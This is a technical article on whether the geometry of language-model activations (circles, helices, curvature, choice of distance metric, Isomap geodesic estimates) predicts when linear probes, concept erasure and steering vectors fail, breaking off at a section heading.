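# Using the geometry of activations to predict when linear interpretability tools will fail

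## Activations, three linear tools and curved representations

Linear interpretability tools read, remove or change what a neural network represents by treating each concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal states. Three are widely used: linear probes read a concept, linear concept erasure removes it, and steering vectors push the network's behaviour towards it. These tools take little compute and work for many concepts. From 2024 on, however, researchers showed that some concepts in large language models lie along circles, helices and other curves, which no single direction can fully capture. Manifold learning, the branch of statistics that studies curved shapes in high-dimensional data, already has measures of how such shapes bend. Several groups are now studying whether those measures can predict, before anyone tries a linear tool, whether it will fail.

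### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments. Every layer adds two updates to the vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step as

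h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where i is the token's position, l the layer, a the attention update and m the update from the perceptron. The running total h is known as the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

One sentence therefore yields many activations. For example, from the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train.", a researcher can take the vector at "Monday" after layer 2 or the vector at the full stop after layer 28, and the two may hold quite different information about the day.

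### The probe, the steering vector and erasure

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation h by a weight from a vector w, sums the products and adds a constant b, giving the score w·h + b. Training on labelled activations sets w and b. For a yes-or-no concept, a positive score means "present". For a concept with several values, the probe computes one score per value and predicts the value with the highest score. For a numerical concept, the score is the estimate. The score changes at the same rate everywhere along w, which restricts the probe to a flat boundary between "present" and "absent".

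To build a steering vector, a researcher averages the activations of prompts that show the concept, does the same for prompts that do not, and subtracts:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Every activation moves the same distance in the same direction, wherever it started. The subtraction that produces v also picks up any other difference between the two sets of prompts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, word overlap and answer format among the usual contaminants, so a vector can be wrong for reasons unrelated to curvature.

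Linear erasure is an edit to the activations after which no linear reader does better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a widely used method of the same name, defines this condition precisely as linear guardedness, meaning that for every convex loss (a bowl-shaped penalty for wrong predictions, such as squared error), the best linear reader has an expected loss no lower than that of the best constant. The condition holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation, so a difference-of-means vector computed after erasure is zero. Equal means are sufficient because a linear reader's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, so every class gets the same average output. Replacing the reader's varying outputs with that average never increases the expected loss when the loss is convex, so a constant does as well as any linear reader. The LEACE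 method achieves erasure with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds on the data used to fit the eraser but not necessarily on new data, and that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept. For example, suppose that all activations of class A sit at 0 on a line, while half of class B's sit at −1 and half at +1. Both classes have mean 0, so the concept is linearly guarded, but a classifier that measures distance from 0 separates them perfectly.

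Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they are different mathematical objects. If one coordinate of the activation space is stretched by a factor of ten, a probe needs a weight one tenth as large on that coordinate to give the same scores, while a steering vector computed as the difference between class means becomes ten times larger on it. In general, if an invertible matrix A maps each activation h to Ah, the steering vector v becomes Av and the probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The best direction for reading a concept may therefore differ from the best direction for changing it, even in a flat space.

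### Directions, circles and helices

All three tools assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version (all features) from a weak one (some features), and the strong version has clear counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged on circles, in calendar order, in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. To test whether the two larger models use the circle of days, they overwrote a day's position on it while the model was answering prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole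 activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalized helix, a straight line combined with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it the fitted helix point in place of the true activation during an addition problem. The score for the correct answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the true activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve.

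### What counts as success

"The tool works" means something different for each tool, and a prediction of failure is empty until it names the failure.

A concept is readable if a probe predicts it better than guessing on activations that were not in the probe's training data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, sets a stricter standard called "strong decodability", which requires the probe to still give the right value, without retraining, after an experimenter changes the parts of the input that the concept depends on. A probe that has learned only a correlate of the concept passes the first test but fails the second.

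A concept is erasable for a given class of probes if, after the edit, a newly trained probe from that class does no better than guessing on new data. LEACE always achieves linear guardedness on the data it was fitted to, so the failures worth predicting are leaks to nonlinear probes and leaks on new data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) accordingly describes its erasure result as reduced linear accessibility on held-out data, not as the absence of the information.

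A concept is steerable if the model's behaviour moves towards the target as the steering strength α grows. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly the model prefers the target answer to its opposite at each steering strength, fits a straight line to those values, and uses its slope as the concept's steerability. If the slope is near zero, steering with the vector does little to move the model towards the target, even if the vector separates the two classes well.

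A concept can have any one of these properties without the other two, and experiments on curved concepts show several such cases. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The circle of months is clearly readable at the word "August", but the model does not find the answer by rotating around it. By layer 18, at the last token, it has computed 6 + 8 = 14 in ordinary base-10 form, and it converts 14 into February only later. When the researchers copied that intermediate state into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum (or, for unexplained reasons, the sum plus 100) in over 60% of cases, and never a month. A circle for the answer becomes reliably readable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25. These results are compatible with the finding by Engels and colleagues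 that the circle matters, because a circle can carry the input to a calculation that the model does in another form. Engels and colleagues intervened at the day's own token, where the model uses the circle to identify which day the question is about.

A clean geometric signal can also exist where a linear probe fails. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several small language models of different designs on the same text and found periodic structure in how every model represented the numbers 0 to 999. In the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, a linear probe for a number's last digit scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the probe stayed at chance, even though the LSTM's periodic signal at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's. The averages for the ten digits were separate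 in both models, but in the LSTM individual numbers scattered so widely around those averages, and so much along the directions that separate them, that the classes overlapped. A diagnostic that uses only class averages would miss this overlap.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports tasks that a network can be made to perform by adding a vector to its activations, even though applying its output layer directly to the intermediate activation does not reveal the answer. The output layer is fixed, so a probe trained for the task might still find the answer. The result does rule out using the output layer in this way to test whether steering will work.

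### The vocabulary of curved shapes

A manifold is a shape that looks flat at close range, even if it curves overall. The Earth's surface is an example, since a map of a town can ignore its curvature. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) explain why concepts might form such shapes. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates spaced around the year. They suppose that each value corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that this correspondence is continuous both ways, so that nearby values have nearby directions and nearby directions have nearby values. The representation must then have the same overall form as the concept, so dates form a closed loop and the years of the twentieth century form a curve with two ends. A concept's representation manifold is the curve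 or surface near which its activations lie.

Two points on a manifold are separated by a straight-line distance and a geodesic distance. For two villages on opposite sides of a mountain, the straight-line distance is the length of a tunnel between them, and the geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path over the surface. In activation space, the straight-line distance is the Euclidean distance between two vectors. A steering vector moves an activation along a straight line, through a region where the model may never produce activations on its own. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) measures how far activations depart from a flat geometry by the ratio of the geodesic to the straight-line distance.

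Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the manifold. An ant on a thread can only go forwards or back, so the thread is one-dimensional, even if it winds through a three-dimensional room. Because this number can differ from place to place, researchers usually estimate it around one point at a time and call it the local intrinsic dimension.

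A curve's intrinsic dimension can be smaller than the dimension of the flat subspace needed to contain it, and confusion between the two has muddled the debate about linearity. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1 but fits only into a plane. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are "linear" in the sense that a flat, low-dimensional subspace contains them, but they object to the idea that one direction is enough. Even a plane may be too small. When Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month loops of Mistral 7B in three dimensions instead of two, the loops also rose and fell along the third.

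Extrinsic curvature is how fast a manifold bends away from the flat line or plane that touches it at a point. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube leaves distances along the paper unchanged, but the sheet now curves away from any flat board held against it, and points far apart along the sheet may be close together in the surrounding space. The curvature is called extrinsic because it is relative to that space. Linear tools work in the surrounding space too, so this is the kind of curvature that could cause problems for them.

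### Seven weekdays on a circle

A small example makes the measures and the tools comparable. Place the seven weekdays at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, numbering them from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, so that day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Engels and colleagues used the same formula as the training target for the probe that located the weekday circle in real models.

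| Day | k | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 0° | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 102.9° | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | 3 | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | 4 | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | 5 | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 6 | 308.6° | 0.623 | −0.782 |

Later sections apply each measure and each tool to these seven points.

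Real weekday activations are less regular than an ideal circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found neighbouring days between 44° and 60° apart in Llama-3.1-8B. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, mostly because the preceding words shift all seven days together. Removing that common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23. A more serious problem is that times of day, uncertainty between two days and natural text all failed to fill the arcs between the days, and the model behaved as if it had seven separate states arranged in a circle. The smooth curve from Monday to Tuesday is therefore the researcher's choice, and any geodesic distance measured along it depends on that choice.

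### The question

A single measure of curvature, computed beforehand for a given concept and layer, may not be enough to predict which of the three tools will fail. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 overview from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a simple account of steering, in which vectors work robustly where the underlying geometry is linear and elsewhere have no effect or make the model incoherent. The LSTM's unreadable digits and the unused circle of months are reasons to expect a more complicated answer that differs for each tool.

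The restriction to a given concept and layer matters because small changes in either can reverse the result. Lee and colleagues recount the case of OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. Probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The network and the board were the same, but the first probes were trained on the wrong concept. A curvature measure computed on activations labelled black and white would have described a problem that can be removed by changing the labels.

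## Choosing the activations and the distance measure

Every geometric measure needs a set of points and a rule for the distance between them. The researcher chooses both, and different choices can give the same concept quite different shapes in the same model.

### Layer and token position

Gupta and colleagues expected the early and middle layers to represent the day of the week and the late layers to represent the coming output. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved activations around the circle of days in equal steps and recorded how the model's predictions changed. At layer 2, the predictions changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, they changed much more smoothly. Changes at layer 28 affect the predicted probabilities almost directly, so the smooth curve there may reflect the output and show little about how the model stores days.

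Token position matters because an activation can hold information only from its own token and earlier ones. In "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves.", the activation at "Monday" cannot include information about Tuesday, so Gupta and colleagues used the activation at the final full stop for such prompts. For web text, they used the weekday token, where the circle was clearest. Averaging over all the tokens avoids having to choose a position but dilutes the concept. If the circle were present only at the weekday token, averaging over ten tokens would shrink its radius to a tenth.

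The residual stream is also a safer place to measure than the inside of an attention block. Attention blocks compute "queries" and "keys", vectors whose dot products determine how much each token draws from earlier ones. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product, and so the model's output, unchanged. But the angles among the keys change, so they are not determined by what the model computes. Rotary position encoding, which Llama models use, limits which matrices will work but doesn't remove the problem.

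### Which prompts, and how many

Activations from prompts about weekdays also vary with other things in the prompt, so the whole cloud of activations can have a different shape from the manifold of weekdays. Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days in prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance in order. The first direction mostly encoded the clock time, and the circle of days lay in the plane of the second and third. Estimating the curvature or dimension of the whole cloud would therefore have largely measured the time of day.

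Topic, wording and length can dominate in the same way. For web text, Gupta and colleagues held length constant by cutting every excerpt to 16 tokens ending in a weekday. They made seven versions of each excerpt, one per day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This cancels whatever the preceding words contribute equally to all seven days, and it removed most of the scatter around each day.

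The task in the prompt matters too. The seven weekday names had a combined next-token probability of 0.739 after questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", compared with 0.021 after ordinary sentences about a person's day. Activations read just before the answer to a question may therefore form seven separate groups because the model is about to output one of seven words.

Averaging is a common way to suppress unwanted variation. Gupta and colleagues averaged over 20 sentence templates to get one mean activation per day, then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven means. They checked that the shortest round trip through the means visited the days in calendar order. However, class means discard the scatter that made the LSTM's digits unreadable, and they can lie where there are no activations. For example, if half the activations for an ambiguous prompt sit at Monday's point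 on the weekday circle and half at Wednesday's, their mean lies in exactly Tuesday's direction, at 0.62 of the radius. Gupta and colleagues analysed each cluster separately to avoid mistaking such an average for a real intermediate state.

Paired differences, such as the activation for "Tuesday" minus the activation for "Monday" in the same sentence, cancel the shared context without averaging. They give the distance and direction of the change but not its starting point, so their geometry differs from that of the activations. On the weekday circle, the seven differences from each day to the next lie on another circle, of radius 0.87.

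With too few prompts, a concept that occupies one direction can seem to occupy several. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, generated points with 1,024 independent random coordinates and a label that depended only on the sign of the first. They estimated the difference between the class means, removed that direction, and trained a new probe on fresh data. The probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.881 when the estimate used 100 examples and 0.572 when it used 8,000. Guessing gives 0.5. Removing the true direction would have reduced the probe to guessing, so the concept seemed to occupy further directions only because the estimate was poor.

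### Stretching the weekday circle

The shape of a fixed set of activations depends on how one measures distance. For example, the seven weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, but multiplying every first coordinate by ten stretches the circle into a long, thin ellipse.

| Pair of days | Distance on the circle | Distance after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Monday–Tuesday | 0.87 | 3.85 |
| Tuesday–Wednesday | 0.87 | 8.46 |
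| Wednesday–Thursday | 0.87 | 6.81 |
| Thursday–Friday | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday–Sunday | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Wednesday–Saturday | 1.95 | 1.95 |

Tuesday's nearest neighbour is now Sunday, and Wednesday's is Saturday. The angle between Monday and Tuesday, measured from the centre, has shrunk from 51.4° to 7.1°. The ratio of the distance along the curve to the straight-line distance is 1.57 for any two opposite points on the circle, but on the ellipse it is 1.02 for the two ends of the long axis and 10.2 for the two ends of the short axis.

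Stretching the first coordinate tenfold does not change the best possible linear separation, because a linear probe can divide its first weight by ten. On the original circle, the weights (0.623, 0.782) with the constant −0.8 give only Tuesday a positive score. After the stretch, the weights (0.062, 0.782) with the same constant also give only Tuesday a positive score.

Most probes used in practice are regularised, though, and the stretch does affect them. Their training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which discourages overfitting. A probe that picks out Monday with the weights (1, 0) needs only (0.1, 0) after the stretch, so its penalty falls from 1 to 0.01. The penalty for a probe that reads the second coordinate stays the same. Training with the same penalty strength therefore favours the stretched axis, and probes trained on the original and stretched activations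 can differ in accuracy.

Yao and colleagues group common quantities by the maps that leave them unchanged. Every invertible linear map preserves exact rank (the number of dimensions the centred data span). Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines, the order of nearest neighbours and estimates of intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances, but stretching along one axis can change them. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve distances. For example, a stretched circle is still a one-dimensional curve, but an estimate of its dimension from a finite sample may change.

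Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the last hidden representation of trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix and the following weights by its inverse, which left the predictions identical. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the cosine between two representations changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average Jaccard overlap (members in both lists divided by members in either) of 0.72, which corresponds to one or two of the ten neighbours changing.

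Cain's substitution works because the next operation is linear. In a Transformer, a normalisation step that depends on the activation's length comes before each attention block and perceptron, so one cannot in general stretch the residual stream and compensate in the weights. A researcher may also reply that a steering vector acts in the coordinates the trained model has. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that the geometry can be attributed only to one set of trained weights until someone shows that it is stable across training runs.

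### When a count depends on the coordinates

Whole numbers can depend on the metric too. One popular way to count the directions a concept uses is to train a linear probe, project out its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe fails. Jin and colleagues built a case in which this count changes while the concept stays the same. Let S and N be independent random numbers with a normal distribution, let the label be the sign of S, and let the activation be

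(S + aN, N)

If a = 0, the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves only N, so the count is 1. For any other a, the best weights are proportional to (1, −a), since (S + aN) − aN = S. Projecting out that direction leaves the perpendicular direction (a, 1). The activation along it is proportional to aS + (1 + a²)N, which still contains S, so a second probe succeeds and the count is 2. In both cases, setting the first coordinate to zero removes the concept completely in a single edit.

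A repeat of the test used a finite sample of 4,000 points and a target on a circle, like the weekdays. With no mixing (a = 0), the procedure stopped after one removal in all 20 runs. With a = 1, it always continued past the first removal, averaging 5.75 removals with a cap of eight. Weak mixing (a = 0.25) made no difference, so small distortions need not matter in practice.

The effect also appeared in real features. Jin and colleagues took activations from V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, and successively removed ten directions for whether a hand is touching an object. The remaining AUC was 0.599 in the original coordinates, but 0.791 after invertible maps that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others, even though the researchers rescaled each coordinate to unit variance afterwards. Pure rotations did not change the AUC. The exact figures are exploratory because the researchers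 audited the features on data they had already used to choose the layer, but the algebra does not depend on those figures.

### Euclidean, whitened and output-based distance

Three kinds of distance are in common use. For a small displacement δ between two activations, they assign these squared lengths:

| Metric | Squared length of δ | What makes a displacement long |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | δᵀδ | Large changes in the raw coordinates |
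| Whitened | δᵀΣ⁻¹δ | Changes that are large compared with the usual variation in that direction |
| Output-based | δᵀGδ | Changes that alter the model's predictions |

Whitening multiplies centred activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they have variance 1 in every direction. It turns both the weekday circle and its stretched version into a circle of radius √2, undoing the stretch. It also magnifies noise. If the weekday points had a third coordinate with random scatter of 0.01, whitening would enlarge that scatter a hundredfold, giving the third coordinate as much variance as each of the other two.

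Whitened distances are the same in all linear coordinate systems only if Σ is exact and invertible. With 140 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, Σ cannot be invertible. Researchers then blend Σ with the identity matrix or set a minimum value for its variances, but Jin and colleagues show that such fixes generally make the distances depend on the coordinate system again.

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses another version, which replaces Σ with the covariance of the model's output vectors (one for each token in the vocabulary). The aim is to make concepts that can vary independently roughly perpendicular. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether this helps carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models. Whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. Whitening with the same variances but random directions beat it in 51.0%, so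 on this task, at least, the covariance's own directions added nothing.

Output-based metrics compare activations by their effect on the model's output. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) treats two final-layer activations as close if they give similar probabilities for the next token. It measures this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A path between two activations can then be straight in two senses. Halfway along the ordinary straight line between a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", both names lose probability and words that suit either context, such as "the", gain it. If the path is instead straight in what are called "dual" coordinates, its midpoint gives an equal mixture of the two predictions.

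### The Fisher metric pulled back from the output

Probes and steering vectors usually act on earlier layers, which affect the output less directly. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the output-based distance to those layers in three steps.

First, a small change δ in an activation changes the final-layer activation by about Jδ, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) holds the rates of change through all the layers in between. Second, a small change Δ in the final activation changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀHΔ. The matrix H, the Fisher information, is the covariance of the output vectors when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. Third, substituting Jδ for Δ gives

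KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric. A two-token example shows why it is so uneven. If the tokens have probabilities p and 1 − p and output vectors u and w, then H = p(1 − p)(u − w)(u − w)ᵀ. Movement orthogonal to u − w has zero length, and the length of movement along u − w shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, in 100 contexts at each of four layers. They compared G with the closest multiple of the identity matrix, which gives Euclidean distance up to scale. The median relative difference was over 97% at every layer. They also computed an effective dimension, which is 768 if all directions matter equally and 1 if only one matters. Its median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, or 2.4% and 17.1% of the 768 dimensions.

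The 97% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a metric that weighted a tenth of the dimensions equally and ignored the rest would already differ from the Euclidean one by 95%. The effective dimension is easier to interpret, but it differs from the intrinsic dimension of the activations. It counts the directions in which moving an activation slightly would change the next token, whether or not real activations vary in those directions. G also varies between activations, and it ignores effects that appear only at later tokens.

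A steering comparison on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", shows the practical value of G. Wang and colleagues steered once with G and once with the identity matrix, which gives the Euclidean version, and matched how much the two changed the verb form. The Euclidean version disturbed unrelated predictions more, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, and by 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B at early and middle layers. At the deepest layer tested in each of the two larger models, the difference was not significant.

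### Preprocessing

Centring, or subtracting a mean, doesn't change distances, but it can change cosines a lot. Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90 on the weekday circle. Adding a third coordinate of 10 to every day raises the cosine to 0.98 without changing the distance between any two days. The choice of mean also matters. Gupta and colleagues cancelled context shifts excerpt by excerpt, and subtracting the overall mean would not have removed those shifts.

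Scaling every activation to length 1 can create curvature. For example, it turns the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) into a quarter circle, which raises the ratio of path length to straight-line distance from 1 to 1.11. Scaling can also delete information. Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved towards the centre of the circle when prompts expressed more doubt between two days, with a mean radius 21 to 27% smaller at an even split. Rescaling positions in that plane to a constant radius would erase this signal. Without scaling, however, raw distances at two layers are not comparable, because activation lengths grow from layer to layer.

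A few outlier coordinates can outweigh all the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in the final layers of models such as Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 text encoders and finds that the share of variance in the largest coordinate predicts how far other similarity measures outperform the cosine, with a correlation of 0.95. Scaling to unit length did not help. Projecting out the dominant directions helped, but it also removes any useful information in them.

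Reducing the data with PCA before measuring carries a similar risk. In the clock-time prompts, keeping only the first component would have preserved the hours but discarded the circle of days. Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions tend to lie away from the directions in which the model's output vectors vary most, and that this tendency was stronger than for random directions in 13 of 17 models. Their evidence concerns the variance of output vectors, not activations, but it is another reason not to assume that high-variance directions hold the concept.

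### What to fix and report

With so many reasonable options, one of them is likely to fit any outcome afterwards. A researcher who wants to predict a tool's failure should therefore settle the following before trying the tool, and report it:

- the model, the layer, the site within the layer, and the token position or pooling rule
- the prompt templates, the number of prompts per concept value, and the controls for topic, length and wording
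- whether the points are single activations, class means or paired differences, with the scatter within each class if they are means
- the mean subtracted, any scaling of lengths, the treatment of outlier coordinates, and the number of principal components kept
- the metric, including how the covariance was estimated or, for an output-based metric, which predictions it covers
- the probe's loss and regularisation, and the stopping rule of any repeated procedure
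- the same measurement under at least one other defensible metric

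## Comparing distance along the manifold with straight-line distance

Once the activations and the metric are fixed, the most direct test for curvature is to compare the distance between each pair of points along the manifold (the geodesic distance) with the straight-line distance through the surrounding space. The straight-line distance can be computed from the coordinates, but the geodesic distance is harder to get because a researcher has only a sample of points and must estimate the surface between them.

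### Isomap

The usual way to estimate geodesic distance comes from Isomap, a method that Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced in 2000 for drawing curved data in a few dimensions. Its key idea, according to *Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020), is that shortest paths through a graph of nearby points approximate distances on the manifold. The full procedure has four steps:

1. **Neighbourhood graph.** Join each point to its K nearest neighbours, or to every point within a fixed radius ε. Give each edge the straight-line distance between its ends as its length.
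2. **Shortest paths.** For every pair of points, find the route through the graph with the smallest total length. That total is the estimated geodesic distance.
3. **Classical multidimensional scaling.** Put the squared path lengths in a matrix S and compute B = −½HSH, where H is the matrix that subtracts the mean. The eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the new coordinates.
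4. **Residual variance.** Compute 1 − R², where R is the correlation between the path lengths and the straight-line distances in the new coordinates. Repeat with one, two, three or more coordinates and look for the point where the value stops falling much.

The first two steps are enough to compare the two kinds of distance. The other two test whether straight-line distances in a flat space of a few dimensions can match the path lengths.

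For the weekday circle with K = 2, step 1 joins each day to the days before and after it, which gives a ring of seven edges. The shortest path from Monday to Thursday runs through Tuesday and Wednesday. In step 3, the two largest eigenvalues of B are both 6.31, and the resulting coordinates place the days on a circle of radius 1.34. The residual variance is 0.027. Isomap has enlarged the circle slightly to fit the longer distances, but it has not unrolled it.

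B also has two eigenvalues of −1.34. A negative eigenvalue means that no set of points in a flat space of any dimension reproduces the distances exactly. *A Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction Framework Using Smooth Geodesics* (2017) attributes such failures to the error in approximating geodesics by graph paths, but on a closed loop the exact geodesics fail too. The arc lengths between the weekdays are proportional to the path lengths in the graph, so using arc lengths instead gives eigenvalues with the same signs.

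How well shortest paths recover the underlying values depends on the shape of the set those values form. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (2021) derives conditions under which path lengths on the manifold are proportional to straight-line distances between the values. One condition is that the set of values is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its members. A flat sheet with a hole violates this condition. Paths between points on opposite sides of the hole must go round it, so they are longer than the straight line even though the sheet doesn't bend.

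### Two ways to summarise the comparison

The distortion ratio of a pair of points is the geodesic distance divided by the straight-line distance, with both in the same units. When the geodesic is a path through the graph, the ratio is never below 1. Researchers usually report its mean over many pairs. On the weekday circle, each row of the following table describes seven pairs of days:

| Steps apart | Straight line | Path in the graph | Exact arc | Ratio (graph) |
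|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.564 | 1.736 | 1.795 | 1.110 |
| 3 | 1.950 | 2.603 | 2.693 | 1.335 |

The mean ratio over all 21 pairs is 1.15. The path through the graph is about 3% shorter than the arc because it joins neighbouring days with straight lines. With exact arc lengths, the mean would be 1.19.

Neighbouring days have a ratio of 1, and all the distortion comes from days further apart. Using only the mean, we would assign the same curvature to a steering vector from Monday to Tuesday and one from Monday to Thursday, although the second crosses the middle of the circle. It is better to report both the mean and the ratio for the pair of values the tool will use.

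The other summary is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, used it to test whether gene-activity profiles of single cells lie near a flat subspace. They built Isomap graphs with K from 5 to 45. The correlation was very low for a "Swiss roll", a sheet rolled into a spiral, but above 0.9 for human sperm-producing tissue, which they took as strong evidence that the tissue data are approximately linear.

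A correlation above 0.9 does not rule out strong curvature. It is 0.987 on the weekday circle and 0.979 on a completely filled circle. On a circle, straight-line distance increases with arc length all the way to the opposite side, and the relationship is close enough to linear to give a high correlation. The correlation is low for the Swiss roll because the roll brings distant parts of the sheet close together. The correlation can therefore detect that kind of folding, but a threshold of 0.9 would misclassify a circle, the best-documented curved shape in language models, as flat.

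### Too few neighbours and too many

The result depends on K and can be too high or too low. With K = 1 on a slightly irregular weekday circle, each day links to whichever of its two neighbours happens to be nearer. The graph may split into Monday–Tuesday, Wednesday–Thursday and Friday–Saturday–Sunday, with no path between the pieces. At best, the days form a single chain. The two days at its ends are adjacent on the circle but six edges apart in the graph, so their ratio is about 6.

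With larger K, edges begin to cut across the circle:

| K | Largest ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.335 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 1.247 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

At K = 6 every day is joined to every other, so all the paths are straight lines and the circle seems perfectly flat. Seven points are an extreme case, but the same happens in larger samples whenever the neighbourhoods are wide compared with the bends in the manifold.

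When a curve comes back close to itself, a single wrong edge can distort many distances. Suppose the years 1900 to 1999 are spaced one unit apart along a horseshoe whose ends are five units from each other. If K is large enough to join 1900 to 1999, the distance between them drops from 99 to 5. The new edge also shortens the route between any two years more than 52 years apart, so it changes 1,128 of the 4,950 distances. *Topological Stability* (2019) calls such edges short-circuit errors and proposes filtering candidate neighbours by an angle test as well as by distance.

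No value of K is correct in general. Modell and colleagues used the smallest value that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small. They add that short circuits can still cause enormous errors and that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand. This is a problem for a diagnostic, because someone who expects a certain shape may remove the edges that contradict it. *Estimating degrees of freedom in motor systems* instead balances the variance in path lengths that the flat map fails to capture against the share of points outside the largest connected piece. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, drew Isomap plots of concepts in a vision-language model at several neighbourhood sizes. The structure faded as K grew under ordinary training, but persisted when they added a training objective that groups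 similar images.

Researchers should compute the ratio over a range of K, report the share of points in the largest piece for each K, and trust the ratio only if it stays about the same over much of that range. But even a stable ratio can come from something other than curvature.

### A flat cloud with a ratio of 2

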